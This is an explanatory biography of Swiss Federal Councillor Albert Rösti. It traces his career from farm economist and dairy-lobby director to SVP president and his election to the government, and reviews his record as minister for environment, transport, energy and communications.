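# Albert Rösti: career and record as a Swiss Federal Councillor

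## What did Albert Rösti do outside politics before he joined the government?

Albert Rösti (born 1967) is a Swiss agronomist and politician who has sat in the Federal Council, Switzerland's national government, since January 2023. He heads the Federal Department of the Environment, Transport, Energy and Communications (DETEC). He belongs to the right-wing Swiss People's Party (SVP), the largest party in the National Council, the bigger chamber of parliament, where he held a seat from 2011 until he joined the government. Before and during his political career, he worked for the canton of Bern, ran the national dairy farmers' association, owned a consultancy and presided over several lobby groups. Two of these groups represented fuel traders and car importers, whose business depends heavily on decisions that his department now prepares.

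### The Swiss government and DETEC

The Federal Council has seven members of equal rank, each in charge of one department. Switzerland has no prime minister. One of the seven serves as president for a year, a role that World Radio Switzerland called largely ceremonial in its report on Rösti's election. The two chambers of parliament, rather than voters, elect the councillors in a joint sitting called the United Federal Assembly. Councillors serve four-year terms, during which parliament cannot dismiss them. The large parties divide the seats among themselves under a long-standing agreement, so when two councillors retired at the end of 2022, everyone knew in advance which parties would supply the successors.

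This arrangement puts political opponents in one cabinet, and a rule called collegiality keeps it workable. The seven decide as a body, and each then defends the decision in public, even after arguing against it in private. Early in Rösti's term, in January 2023, the news service Table.Media observed in *Switzerland* (2023) that he now had to defend the government's climate course against his own convictions and his own party. Collegiality also limits what a minister can do with a department, since any matter that goes to the full Council needs a majority of the seven.

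Rösti was mayor of the Bernese municipality of Uetendorf, which held a reception for him where Ueli Maurer, the retiring councillor whose seat he took, spoke. Newspapers had written that Rösti was at the top of his career ladder. According to Gemeinde Uetendorf's *Uetendorf empfängt Bundesrat Albert Rösti* (2022), Maurer joked that his successor had finally reached the bottom, because the people come first, then parliament, and only then the government. Swiss voters can overrule both government and parliament. With 100,000 signatures, citizens can force a national vote on a change to the constitution (a popular initiative), and with 50,000 they can call a referendum on a law that parliament has just passed.

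DETEC is responsible for roads, railways, aviation, the power grid, communication networks and environmental protection. The Swiss Federal Council acknowledges in his official biography, *Albert Rösti*, that combining infrastructure users and protection interests in one department often creates conflicting objectives. For example, a new reservoir in an Alpine valley advances the department's energy goals but conflicts with its environmental ones, and the minister has to settle the matter before it reaches the other six members of the Federal Council. In 2024 DETEC had 2,551 full-time positions and spent 14.76 billion francs, much of it on railways and roads.

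### Farm economics and the canton of Bern

Rösti grew up in Kandersteg, a mountain village in the canton of Bern, and went to upper-secondary school in Thun. He studied agronomy at ETH Zurich, a federal institute of technology, graduating in 1994 and earning a doctorate in technical sciences there in 1997. He also qualified as a teacher, and the first job the government lists for him is teaching agricultural subjects.

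Rösti's research dealt with the effects of direct payments to farmers, then a new question in Swiss farm policy. Switzerland had long supported its farmers through high prices. In the 1990s, under pressure from world surpluses and international trade negotiations, the federal government lowered those prices step by step and made up part of the lost income with direct payments, which farmers receive regardless of how much they produce. The journal Agrarforschung Schweiz lists a 1997 paper by Rösti, R. Jörin and P. Rieder on how these payments affect the structure of farming, chiefly the number of farms, their size and how quickly they close. Such payments can remove the incentive to overproduce while sustaining farms that would have closed if prices had simply been lowered. Fifteen years after the paper, Rösti was lobbying parliament over the design of the same kind of payment.

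Rösti joined the canton of Bern's Department of Economic Affairs in 1998, became its deputy secretary general in 2001 and served as secretary general from 2003 to 2006. During his first two years as deputy, he completed an MBA at the University of Rochester in the United States, through its joint programme with the University of Bern.

An elected politician heads each cantonal department, and the secretary general is the senior official who coordinates its offices, oversees its budget and personnel, and prepares the business that the politician takes to the cantonal government. The secretary general has little public profile but sees closely how a proposal moves through an administration, which is useful knowledge for the lobbyist and minister Rösti later became.

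### The dairy farmers' association

After his job with the canton, Rösti became director of Swiss Milk Producers (SMP), the national association of dairy farmers, known to the public by its brand Swissmilk. SMP is a cooperative founded in 1907. When Rösti left in 2013, it represented 23,000 producers through twelve regional organisations and had 101 permanent employees. It lobbied for farmers, advertised milk and dairy products, and provided services to its members.

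The largest change of those years was the end of milk quotas. For about three decades the federal government had capped how much milk each farm could deliver. It let producers leave the scheme early from 2006 and abolished it in 2009, a few years into Rösti's directorship. Without a cap, a farm can earn more by delivering more milk, but when many farms do so, the surplus lowers the price for all of them. Voluntary limits do not solve the problem, because farms that don't take part still gain when the others deliver less. SMP therefore wanted producers to have the right to manage supply themselves, with a federal order making their rules binding on all producers, including non-members.

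It did not get this. In Schweizer Milchproduzenten SMP's *Geschäftsbericht 2012* (2013), the annual report for Rösti's last full year, the association's president, Peter Gfeller, wrote a bleak farewell. He recalled that SMP had started with high aims for a new market order and had repeatedly lowered them. He wrote that it now had no instruments for defending the farmers' economic interests. The joint body of producers and processors had not worked as it should in the previous four years, he added, and the two sides had very unequal bargaining power. Gfeller put much of the blame on SMP's own members, whose intentions differed too much.

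The Emmentaler cheese market was an example of what SMP feared. Producers controlled their total output centrally until they were forced to stop in the spring of 2011. SMP said this was the main trigger of a price collapse that left many cheese dairies with only about 5.50 francs a kilogram, while the high-quality milk used for the cheese fetched less than ordinary industrial milk. In June 2012 a large majority of the Emmentaler trade agreed to bring the controls back, but the responsible federal department postponed its decision until 2013. SMP was a party to the dispute, and an opponent of supply controls would have pointed to overproduction or weak demand.

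Rösti entered the National Council at the end of 2011 and remained SMP's director. This gave the association an advantage it had lacked for some time, because the dairy farmers' chief lobbyist could argue their case inside parliament as it debated farm policy for 2014 to 2017. In the annual report, he openly described this as a benefit of his first year in the National Council.

SMP's lobbying had mixed results. It persuaded parliament, against the Federal Council's proposal, to keep two supplements in the law itself: 15 Rappen (hundredths of a franc) for each kilogram of milk made into cheese, and three Rappen for milk from cows that eat no silage, a fermented fodder that can spoil raw-milk cheese. Rösti valued the two at about 1.2 billion francs over the four years. When the government cut the annual payment for each dairy cow from 450 to 400 francs, SMP got half of the cut reversed.

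SMP lost on market policy. Parliament refused to let the government make supply measures binding, which also ruled out a compulsory fund for disposing of producers' surpluses. It based grassland payments on area alone, although SMP and the national farmers' union had proposed grading them by the number of animals a farm kept. SMP argued that its proposed limits would have prevented more intensive farming. An alliance of left-wing, Green and free-trade liberal members disagreed and won over enough of the centre-right to prevail. Rösti concluded that division among the farmers had led to their narrow defeats, since they had won on the issues where they were united.

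Dairy farmers' incomes were low throughout. According to the association's figures, a full-time family worker on a valley dairy farm earned around 40,000 francs a year, and one in the mountains around 30,000. Among the valley farms whose full costs advisers had analysed, the best quarter made about 25 francs an hour, the middle half 15 and the weakest quarter just under five. SMP's stated aim was an income comparable to that of other workers with similar qualifications, and Gfeller admitted that the sector had not reached it. It is doubtful how far the director was responsible for this, since SMP had little power over prices or federal law.

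Rösti announced his resignation early in 2013 and explained it in the same annual report. He wrote that competition among the organisations that sold the farmers' milk had kept SMP from pushing through a price rise that the market would have supported. People with commercial posts in those organisations also helped run SMP, which was supposed to represent all farmers, and he wanted the two roles separated. He said he had less and less room to represent the producers and hoped his departure would start a renewal. He added that he was leaving SMP with sound finances and a good operating structure.

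The handover took most of the year. At the end of May the delegates elected Hanspeter Kern to succeed Gfeller, who was also leaving. On 3 June Rösti handed day-to-day management to his deputy, Kurt Nüesch (Schweizer Milchproduzenten SMP, *Hanspeter Kern ist der neue Präsident der SMP*, 2013). Rösti's term ended at the end of August, and Nüesch became director on 1 September (Schweizer Milchproduzenten SMP, *SMP regelt Nachfolge in der Direktion*, 2013). Kern agreed to leave the board of the dairy company Nordostmilch and give up the presidency of a regional producers' cooperative, the kind of separation Rösti had asked for.

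### Consultancy and lobbying

In 2013, when he was already a politician, Rösti set up his own company, Büro Dr. Rösti GmbH. It offered public affairs, project management and consulting services to business and politics, according to *Auto-Switzerland* from the trade magazine autosprint.ch. Public affairs is the industry's term for representing clients' interests to politicians and officials.

Swiss law allowed this. The national parliament is part-time by design, and most members keep a job or take on outside posts. As a safeguard, the Parliament Act of 2002, reprinted in the Bundesversammlung's *Register der Interessenbindungen* (2025), its register of interests, requires members to declare their outside interests in writing when they take office and again at the start of each year. Voters can use such a register to see whom a member works for, but it does not stop the member from voting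 on that client's business.

Rösti held association posts first in farming, then in energy and later in the car sector. From 2007 to 2014 he was president of the Agricultural Information Service, which does public relations for Swiss farming. In May 2014 he became president of AVES (Action for a Sensible Energy Policy), which had long campaigned for nuclear power. A year later he succeeded Caspar Baader, a fellow SVP politician, as president of Swissoil, the association of fuel traders.

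The last of these presidencies was of the car importers' association, called auto-suisse in French and auto-schweiz in German. Its members elected Rösti unanimously on 17 May 2022 for a three-year term. Auto-suisse (2022) reported that he assured them of his "unreserved commitment to the concerns of motorised individual mobility". When the board nominated him, he had also spoken of preparing Switzerland for new drive systems and automated driving. At the meeting that elected him, the director of the Federal Roads Office, Jürg Röthlisberger, briefed the importers on how Switzerland might fund its roads in future. Less than eight months later, Rösti became Röthlisberger's superior as head of DETEC, the department that includes the Roads Office.

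Parliament elected Rösti to the government on 7 December 2022. The same day, the youth movement Climate Strike said that parliament had chosen "the top car and oil lobbyist" in the middle of a climate crisis, according to the news agency AP's *Swiss climate activists lament election of oil lobbyist* (2022). AP noted that he had campaigned successfully against a bill to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions. Climate Strike called on the other councillors to keep him away from the vacant environment and energy ministry, DETEC. But by the next day Moneycab, a Swiss business news site, was reporting that he would take over the department, which World Radio Switzerland thought he would have wanted.

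At a news conference after the vote, Rösti said he would leave all his lobbying positions by the end of the year. He had already given up the presidency of Swissoil. autosprint.ch's *Auto-Schweiz* reported that the car importers had confirmed he would leave at the end of December, after seven months in the post, and had begun looking for a successor. By early January 2023 he was also dissolving his consultancy.

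These steps addressed the complaint that a minister should not work for companies whose rules he helps to write. Climate Strike's broader objection was to the policies he had fought for on behalf of those industries, and his resignations did not show whether he had changed his mind about them.

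## How did he rise through the SVP and win a seat in the government?

### From Uetendorf to the National Council

Rösti began his political career in Uetendorf, a municipality of about 6,000 people near Thun. According to Moneycab, he became president of the local SVP about two decades before he joined the Federal Council. He joined the municipal council, the local executive, in 2008 and was mayor, a part-time job, from 2014 until the end of 2022. The SVP held four of the council's seven seats, according to Gemeinde Uetendorf's *Gemeindepräsidium Uetendorf* (2023).

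Rösti first ran for higher office in 2010, when he sought a seat in the government of the canton of Bern and lost. He had been a senior official in the canton until a few years earlier. The canton's voters elected him to the National Council the following year. He sat on its committee for the environment, spatial planning and energy, and his main subjects were energy and farming, whereas the SVP had grown mainly through its opposition to immigration and to closer ties with the European Union (EU).

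Within the party, Rösti helped run the campaign for the popular initiative against mass immigration, which voters narrowly approved in February 2014. He then managed the SVP's campaign for the 2015 parliamentary election. He set out his plan a year before the election in a speech, *SVP bi de Lüt* (Rösti, 2014). He wanted to persuade people who had supported the SVP's initiatives that they also had to vote for the party, because parliament and the Federal Council decide how to carry out what voters have approved.

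The SVP gained 11 seats in 2015, for a total of 65, and won 29.4% of the vote. Müller (2016), in *Major shake-up at the top*, an article for Swiss citizens living abroad, called Rösti's campaign successful and "reasonably moderate". He thought the party could risk moderation because it had already absorbed almost everyone to its right and was now after the voters of other conservative parties, whom a shriller campaign might have put off.

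Rösti himself failed to win a seat that autumn in the Council of States, the smaller chamber of parliament, which represents the cantons. He also applied for the Federal Council, where a retirement gave the SVP the chance to regain a second seat, but he withdrew in November. Bühlmann (2024), in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*, a University of Bern chronicle of Swiss politics, counts him among six of the party's eleven applicants who had no chance or did not make the shortlist. The seat went to Guy Parmelin, now Rösti's party colleague in the government.

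### Party president

Two months later, in January 2016, the SVP's president, Toni Brunner, surprised a meeting of the party's office-holders by announcing that he would step down in April. The leadership proposed Rösti as his successor at the same meeting, according to the party's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2016*. Müller found this "remarkably autocratic" for a party that sees itself as the guardian of direct democracy, since it cut off any wider debate. The delegates elected Rösti, the only candidate, in April.

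A Swiss party president manages the organisation, plans its campaigns and speaks for it in public. By an unwritten rule, the president should also have a seat in parliament. The president has no authority over the party's federal councillors, who are bound by collegiality. In the SVP, the post is unpaid and the president has to stand for re-election every two years.

The leadership committee proposed in the SVP's *Organigramm 2016* (2016) put Christoph Blocher in charge of strategy. Blocher, a billionaire and former federal councillor, was the party's father figure and main source of money, and Müller expected him to keep controlling it from behind the scenes. Müller described Rösti, the new president, as reserved, well connected in other parties and tolerant of dissent, but no less loyal to the party line than Brunner. He thought the SVP might tone down its populism and become a broad conservative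 party under Rösti, or might move further to the right with him as its likeable face.

The party's programme remained as firm under Rösti as before. He concentrated on asylum, security, a liberal economic policy and opposition to EU membership. In 2018 the party confirmed him for another two years. In early 2019 he presented a new programme with about 260 goals and demands, and the delegates adopted it unanimously.

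The SVP lost the main national votes it forced in those years and did not repeat its success of 2014. In June 2016 about 67% of voters approved a revision of the asylum law that the party had challenged by referendum. In May 2017 about 58% approved an energy law that Rösti had campaigned against. An SVP initiative to place the Swiss constitution above international treaties failed in November 2018, with about 66% against. Another, to end the free movement of people between Switzerland and the EU, failed in September 2020, a month after he left the presidency, with about 62% against. The party had often lost such votes before Rösti led it, and they also kept its issues in the news.

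A dispute over a poster in August 2019 showed the limits of Rösti's moderation. The SVP's poster for the coming election showed worms eating an apple, five of them in the colours of rival parties and one carrying the EU flag. The slogan asked whether "the left and the nice" should be allowed to destroy Switzerland. Several SVP politicians objected, including Werner Salzmann, the party's president in the canton of Bern. Rösti defended the poster, telling the newspaper SonntagsBlick that the fine Swiss apple really was being hollowed out, for example by taxes and immigration. *Sélection d'article sur la politique suisse* (Gianola, 2024), from the same Bern chronicle, reports press speculation that the party wanted to turn attention from climate change to Europe.

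### The 2019 defeat and his resignation

In the October 2019 election, the SVP lost 12 of its 65 seats in the National Council, and its share of the vote fell by 3.8 percentage points to 25.6%. It remained the largest party, with 53 seats, but no other party lost as much. It had aimed to hold all 65 seats, increase its share of the vote and gain at least one seat in the Council of States, but achieved only the last of these.

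Emanuel Waeber, the SVP's general secretary, acknowledged in its *Jahresbericht 2019* that the party had fallen far short. He blamed a worldwide "green wave", daily media coverage of it, the hot summer of 2018 and many street protests. He wrote that the SVP had been too late in countering these with energy and facts. This was partly a criticism of the campaign, and so of the leadership, although Waeber did not name Rösti.

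The leadership still praised its president. One unnamed member told the newspaper NZZ that he had been very hard-working and visible in the campaign. Blocher called the results "not nice" but "no catastrophe", and said no change of leadership was planned. According to Gianola, the press suspected the party had expected even heavier losses. Rösti himself had won 128,252 votes, more than any other candidate in the country.

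Even so, he announced before the end of the year that he would step down in the spring. His main reason, according to 1815.ch's *Rösti tritt im Frühling ab*, was that the SVP had to rebuild in the cantons, which would take more time than he could give. He also thought he was wrong for the job, calling himself someone who shapes things rather than a restructurer and saying that intervening firmly in the cantonal parties did not suit him. He timed his departure around the 2023 election because a new president would need most of the four years to prepare for it. At 52, and without a salary from the party, he also had to think about how to earn a living in the long run.

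The SVP had just campaigned against "the left and the nice" when the interviewer asked Rösti whether his conciliatory manner had been wrong for the party. Rösti said that there was nothing bad about being nice and that his manner had suited the SVP, because a party that had grown so fast had needed someone to balance its different sides.

His critics on the right thought he was too accommodating. Roger Köppel, an SVP National Councillor and the editor of the weekly Weltwoche, wrote in 2022 that Rösti had the temperament of a yes-man. Köppel was attacking his candidacy for the government, but he was criticising the same quality that Rösti had presented as his strength as party president. The party's later results do little to support this criticism. Rösti's successor, Marco Chiesa, won the 2023 election with what The Swiss Times' *Short-term party president Chiesa sees his mission as accomplished*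 (2023) described as a "hard line and conciliatory style", a description that would also fit Rösti. The prominence of climate change probably hurt the SVP more in 2019 than Rösti's manner did.

The coronavirus pandemic delayed the handover, so Rösti led the SVP through the first months of emergency rule. Swissinfo's *Swiss People’s Party says government ‘too powerful’* reported that he approved of the government's decision in March 2020 to declare an "extraordinary situation", but wanted power to return to the cantons and ruled out a second national lockdown. He also criticised parliament for giving 65 million francs to daycare centres, which he would have left to the cantons. On 22 August 2020 the delegates elected Chiesa, a member of the Council of States from Ticino, according to the SVP's *Jahresbericht 2020*.

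### The race for Maurer's seat

Rösti was an ordinary National Councillor again when Ueli Maurer, the SVP's finance minister, announced on 30 September 2022 that he would retire at the end of the year. Maurer was 71 and had been in the government for 14 years. He had said he would stay at least until the 2023 election, so the news was something of a surprise. The next day most newspapers named Rösti as the favourite to succeed him. The only weakness the tabloid Blick saw was that Blocher might veto him.

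Many other possible candidates soon ruled themselves out, and five people applied. Salzmann, by now a member of the Council of States, applied first, on 6 October, and Rösti followed four days later. The others were Heinz Tännler and Michèle Blöchliger, ministers in the small cantons of Zug and Nidwalden, and Hans-Ueli Vogt, a law professor from Zurich who had left the National Council in 2021 because he did not enjoy parliamentary work.

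The Bernese SVP unanimously nominated both of its candidates and left the choice to a national search committee chaired by Caspar Baader, Rösti's predecessor as president of the fuel traders' association. The committee found all five candidates electable and advised the party's members of parliament to put forward two names, which is the usual practice and gives the other parties a choice.

The group met on 18 November. Rösti won a place at once with 26 of 51 votes, ahead of Vogt with 13, Salzmann with five, Blöchliger with four and Tännler with one. For the second place, Vogt and Salzmann tied three times at 25 votes each before Vogt won in the fifth round, probably because someone who had been abstaining took a side. This account comes from press reports collected by Bühlmann (2025) in *Sélection d'article sur la politique suisse*. The NZZ attributed the long contest to fear within the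 group that Vogt would attract votes from the left and keep Rösti out.

Rösti was ahead partly because, as a former party president, he knew members of every party and, unlike Vogt, still sat in parliament. The NZZ complained that his candidacy was boring because he hardly ever offended anyone, but added that this was important for winning enough votes. SonntagsBlick thought it helped that he worked on energy policy rather than the SVP's core issues. Other parties found him more predictable than Vogt. Shortly before the vote, a prediction market used by 149 political scientists put his chance of winning at 87%.

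The objections came from both left and right. The left-wing weekly WoZ asked why an "oil king" who had done so much damage was so popular, and the press regularly wrote about his many lobbying posts. Weltwoche feared that he would abandon the SVP's course once in office, and Köppel called him a "Trojan horse".

### The hearings and the ballot

In the week before the election, the candidates presented themselves to the other parties. They first appeared before parliament's farm lobby, a group of about 30 members. This was a friendly audience for Rösti, a former director of the dairy farmers' association. One participant said he plainly knew farming from experience, but the group did not endorse anyone.

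The Liberals (FDP) and the Green Liberals considered both SVP candidates electable and, like the Centre party, left their members free to choose. The Green Liberals mainly wanted to know which of the two would be more willing to depart from his party's line to reach compromises in the government. One newspaper found Rösti much more nervous than Vogt at the hearings, but some of the members who had questioned them thought Vogt seemed more fragile.

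The left did not try to block the SVP. The Social Democrats said they would vote for one of the two official candidates, although both were far from their own positions. The Greens had decided in October not to contest the seat, because no other party would discuss giving them one. They invited SVP candidates to a hearing for the first time, then recommended neither, calling both a risk to the climate, biodiversity and human rights.

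Parliament elected Rösti on 7 December in the first round of voting. The Swiss Federal Council's *Details of elections to the Federal Council* records 245 ballots, two of them blank, so the majority needed to win was 122 of the 243 valid votes. Rösti received 131 votes, Vogt received 98, and other people received 14. The SVP had only 53 National Councillors and a handful of members in the smaller chamber, so more than half of Rösti's votes must have come from other parties.

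In his acceptance speech he promised to stand by his convictions and work constructively on solutions that would preserve what existed and change it cautiously where necessary. The Tages-Anzeiger wrote that there had been plenty of drama among the Social Democrats but none in the SVP. The French-language paper Le Temps gave much of the credit for his win to the Bernese SVP, which had been ready for Maurer's departure when the Zurich party was not. It added that Vogt had probably suffered from a reputation for not being tough enough.

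### How he got DETEC

Rösti's preferred department, DETEC, was opening up because its head, the Social Democrat Simonetta Sommaruga, had unexpectedly announced on 2 November that she too would leave at the end of the year. Parliament elected Elisabeth Baume-Schneider from the canton of Jura to Sommaruga's seat, over the favourite, Eva Herzog, in the third round.

The seven councillors divide the departments among themselves, and sitting members state their wishes first. The press expected Rösti to want DETEC but doubted that a new member would get to choose. In 2018 the Council had failed to agree at its first meeting, and the parties had spent the weekend trying to influence the result. To prevent a repeat, the president, Ignazio Cassis, called the members together the day after Rösti's election.

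They decided at that meeting that Karin Keller-Sutter of the FDP would move from justice to finance, Maurer's old department. Baume-Schneider got justice and Rösti got DETEC. The other four stayed where they were, including the Social Democrat Alain Berset, who reportedly would have liked to move to foreign affairs or finance. Blick wrote that the conservative majority had left him no choice, but the Aargauer Zeitung reported that he had not wanted to hand health and social policy to the conservatives.

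The councillors said they had decided by consensus. The Social Democrats disputed this, and their co-president Cédric Wermuth called the outcome an attack on collegiality. Wenger (2023), in *Two new faces in the Swiss government*, observed that the left had lost a key department to the conservatives. However, no rule entitled the Social Democrats to keep it.

Rösti tried to calm these fears at his reception in Uetendorf a week later. He promised not to turn the whole department upside down and drive it into a wall, Gemeinde Uetendorf reported.

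His first term lasted only a year because he and Baume-Schneider were completing their predecessors' terms. After the parliamentary election of October 2023, the new parliament had to elect the entire government. On 13 December 2023 it re-elected Rösti for four years with 189 votes. That was 58 more than the year before, but this time he had no rival from his own party. According to Bühlmann, the six sitting councillors re-elected in 2015 received between 173 and 217 votes, so Rösti's result was ordinary for a re-elected councillor.

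## What has he done as minister for energy, transport, environment and broadcasting?

When Rösti took over DETEC in January 2023, most of the large bills he inherited came from his predecessor or from parliament. To change policy, a federal councillor usually has to persuade the Council either to send parliament a new bill, which takes years and may end in a referendum, or to amend an ordinance, a set of detailed rules that the government issues without a vote in parliament. Rösti has done both, but he has also spent much of his time defending laws he did not initiate, sometimes against his own party.

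### Climate and electricity

Rösti was a known opponent of climate legislation when he entered the government. In 2021 he had helped defeat a revision of the CO2 Act, which won 48.4% of the vote, according to the Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *Popular votes*. Two years later, as minister, he had to argue for the next climate law.

That law began with the Glacier Initiative of 2019, which demanded that Switzerland become climate-neutral by 2050 and stop selling fossil fuels from then on. According to *Entschärfte Klimaschutzvorlage schafft es deutlich ins Ziel* (Flückiger, 2026), the Federal Council shared the goal but wanted more flexibility in reaching it. The National Council's environment and energy committee, on which Rösti sat for the SVP, then drafted an ordinary law because that was quicker than changing the constitution. The Climate and Innovation Act keeps the 2050 target and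 sets goals for buildings, transport and industry. It also subsidises new technology and the replacement of oil and gas heating, which would hardly have benefited the fuel traders Rösti had represented. The National Council passed it by 139 votes to 51 and the Council of States by 38 to 4, with most of the opposition coming from the SVP.

The SVP called a referendum on the law and was the only large party to recommend a No. It argued that the law amounted to a ban on heating oil, gas, diesel and petrol, that demand for electricity would soar, and that solar panels and wind turbines would spoil the landscape. The Yes campaign replied that the law, unlike the one that failed in 2021, contained no new taxes or bans. Rösti campaigned for the law against his party's wishes, as SwissCommunity's *Switzerland aims to become carbon neutral by 2050* reported. In June 2023, 59.1% of voters approved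 it. Rösti commented afterwards, in neutral terms, that Switzerland had "set itself an ambitious target".

The next bill, the electricity supply law, was meant to address the SVP's still unanswered question about where the electricity would come from. The government had sent it to parliament in 2021, when Sommaruga was still the minister. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Act on a Secure Electricity Supply from Renewable Energy Sources*, most of the new solar power was to come from panels on buildings. The law also relaxed planning conditions for 16 named hydropower projects and, in suitable areas, for wind farms and large solar plants, which matter most in winter. These changes make projects more likely to go ahead despite opposition, although local people can still vote on new plants.

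This time the Fondation Franz Weber, which campaigns for animals and landscapes, opposed the bill because it feared for nature in the Alps. The SVP's delegates also recommended a No, although most of the party's National Councillors had voted for the bill. Rösti was therefore on the same side as the Greens, the Social Democrats and the Swiss Energy Foundation, an anti-nuclear group. All three appear in the campaign accounts published by the Swiss Federal Audit Office (SFAO, 2024).

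In March 2024, Moneycab reported, Rösti answered his party by saying that only more domestic renewable power could secure the supply in the short and medium term. In June, 68.7% of voters and every canton approved the bill. The vote was his clearest success in office, although he had inherited the bill.

Environmental groups wanted much more from him. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an association of older Swiss women who had complained that the state was doing too little about climate change. That August the Federal Council replied that its policy met the court's requirements, citing its recent laws, and criticised the court for reading the human rights convention too broadly. Greenpeace, which had supported the women, accused the government of evading the judgment. But Swiss voters have shown little support for faster climate action. In March 2026 they rejected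 an initiative by the Social Democrats and Greens for a large public climate fund. Wenger (2026) noted in *"Vote of confidence" for public broadcaster* that voters followed the government's recommendation on every question that day.

### Nuclear power

Rösti's argument for renewables covered only the short and medium term. For the long term he wanted to keep nuclear power available, as he had for years as president of the lobby group AVES. He had campaigned against the Energy Act that voters approved in 2017, which forbids the government to license new nuclear plants but lets existing ones run as long as they are safe.

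In August 2024 the Federal Council, at Rösti's request, came out in favour of lifting the ban on new nuclear plants. It was responding to the "blackout initiative", a popular initiative to amend the constitution to allow every climate-friendly way of producing electricity. The Council rejected the initiative but offered a counter-proposal that would lift the ban by changing the Nuclear Energy Act. It sent the bill to parliament a year later.

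The Greens and the Social Democrats accused Rösti of disregarding the 2017 vote. They also argued that a new reactor would take decades to plan and build, so it could not help with the shortages he warned about, and that the debate might draw money and attention away from solar and wind power. Rösti replied that the country should not rule out a technology it might need later. In *Safeguarding a Proven Model for Success*, an article for the association of the chemical and pharmaceutical industry, Rösti (2025) asked for equal treatment of all climate-neutral technologies, including new nuclear ones, and warned against dogmatism.

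The critics are right about the timing, but Rösti's argument does not really depend on it. Lifting the ban would not produce electricity by itself, because an investor would still have to find the money for a plant and opponents could call a referendum on its licence.

Nuclear power is the best evidence that Rösti has changed policy. An earlier Federal Council had proposed the ban on new nuclear plants and defended it before the voters. Under Rösti, the Council took the opposite position, which was also his own. He needed three other votes in the Council, where his SVP and the FDP together hold exactly the four seats required for a majority. The Council can only propose a change to the law, which Parliament must pass and opponents can then take to a national vote.

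### Motorways and railways

Rösti's views on roads were already known because he had led the car importers' association. In September 2023, during his first year as minister, parliament approved the next stage of motorway expansion. The six projects, costing just under five billion francs, included wider sections of the A1 near Bern and between Geneva and Nyon, and new tunnels in Basel, St. Gallen and Schaffhausen.

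The official case for expanding the national highways was congestion. Traffic on them had more than doubled since 1990, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Expansion programme for the national highways* (2024), and drivers avoiding the queues were going through villages, making life there less safe and less pleasant. Removing the bottlenecks was expected to bring these drivers back to the motorway.

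Opponents said that wider roads attract more cars, so the queues would return after a few years. The SFAO's *Final figures for the popular vote on 24 November 2024* (2025) shows that the Greens, the Social Democrats, Greenpeace and umverkehR, an association that wants less car traffic, all funded the No campaign. Trade associations were among the funders of the Yes campaign.

Voters rejected the highway expansion Rösti had backed by 1,316,505 votes (52.7%) to 1,181,560 (47.3%), according to the official count reproduced by ElectionGuide. IamExpat's *Switzerland rejects highway expansion and changes to tenancy law* quoted an overjoyed Beat Flach, a Green Liberal National Councillor, as saying people had realised that "mobility problems cannot simply be solved with more roads".

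Rösti gave a different explanation that evening. According to Bluewin's *National roads bill was overloaded for the Federal Council*, he thought the government had put too much into one bill and had failed to show people in other regions what they would gain from it. To support the point about regions, he noted that the Yes vote had been higher near the planned projects. He also said that arguments about the federal budget had put off some voters who were already sceptical of growth.

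This is only partly convincing. IamExpat reported that Basel and French-speaking Switzerland voted No, though each would have received one of the projects. Rural and mountain areas, where the SVP is usually strong, also voted against. The government had a bad year in general, losing five of the twelve national votes of 2024, according to SwissCommunity's *The electorate stops plans for motorway expansion*. Still, Rösti had won over sceptical voters in June, and he could not do so in November for a cause much closer to his convictions.

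Rösti accepted that widening the whole of the A1 was off the agenda. The rail expansion that parliament had already approved was going to cost about 14 billion francs more than planned. He asked ETH Zurich to rank road, rail and urban transport projects together by how urgently the country needs them, looking ahead to 2045. The university delivered its report in October 2025, and the Federal Council planned to bring a new package to parliament in 2027.

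A common ranking makes it harder for each region and each mode of transport to demand its own project regardless of cost. The ranking also included the motorway sections that voters had just rejected, so some of them could be revived. The Greens would see that as ignoring the result. Rösti could reply that voters had rejected the package and not each tunnel in it. That is legally correct, but he would have to make the case to voters in another campaign.

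### Wolves

Wolves returned to Switzerland in the 1990s and have since formed packs in the Alps, where they kill sheep and goats on the summer pastures. For a long time cantons could have wolves shot only after the animals had done a certain amount of damage. In September 2019 parliament passed a revision of the Hunting Act that would have let the cantons act earlier. The SVP supported the change, but voters narrowly rejected it a year later, with 48.1% in favour. Fifteen of the 26 cantons had a Yes majority, but for an ordinary law only the nationwide vote counts.

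Parliament passed a new version of the Hunting Act in December 2022, a few weeks before Rösti took office, and nobody called a referendum. It lets cantons shoot wolves between September and January to prevent future damage, with the consent of the Federal Office for the Environment, which is part of Rösti's department, DETEC.

Rösti was responsible for the ordinance, which largely determined how many wolves this would affect. The government put the new rules into force in December 2023 and set a national minimum of 12 packs, when there were more than 30. Cantons could apply to remove entire packs. Rösti had consulted only selected organisations, and at short notice, so that shooting could begin the same winter.

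Conservation groups were furious, saying that the threshold had no scientific basis and that parliament had wanted to control particular packs, not to remove more than half of all packs. WWF, Pro Natura and BirdLife challenged several of the orders, and the Federal Administrative Court halted those culls while it examined the cases. Rösti answered that wolf numbers were growing very fast, that mountain farmers could not protect their animals everywhere, and that nobody intended to exterminate the species. The permanent version of the rules took effect in February 2025.

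Parliament had clearly decided that cantons should be able to shoot wolves before they attack livestock, but it had not decided on 12 packs. Rösti had discretion over that number, and he used it in favour of the mountain farmers, whose interests he had represented for much of his career.

### The broadcasting fee

Every Swiss household pays an annual fee for radio and television, whether or not it owns a set. Most of the money goes to the public broadcaster, SRG, which makes programmes in all four national languages. The government had already lowered the fee from 451 francs to 365 and then, in 2021, to 335.

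The SVP, the youth wing of the FDP and the trade association sgv thought this was not enough, and in March 2022 they launched a popular initiative to cut the fee to 200 francs and exempt all businesses. Rösti was a member of the initiative's committee (Buchwalder 2026, *Soulagement pour la SSR*). Nine months later he was the government minister responsible for the media.

In June 2024 the Federal Council rejected the initiative because it thought SRG could no longer do its job on so little money. It estimated that SRG's share of the fee would fall to 630 million francs a year, half of what it was receiving. As a concession to the initiative's supporters, the Council decided by ordinance to lower the fee in steps to 300 francs by 2029. From 2027 only firms with a turnover above 1.2 million francs have to pay, up from 500,000, according to easyvote's *SRG-Initiative*, a guide for young voters.

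The left called the cut an excessive concession and criticised Rösti for proposing it after he had helped to start the campaign for a larger one. Households will save 35 francs a year, about a quarter of the 135 that the initiative promised. Although Rösti had signed the initiative, he had to tell voters to reject it. He defended the Council's position that the smaller cut would ease the burden on households and small firms without crippling the broadcaster.

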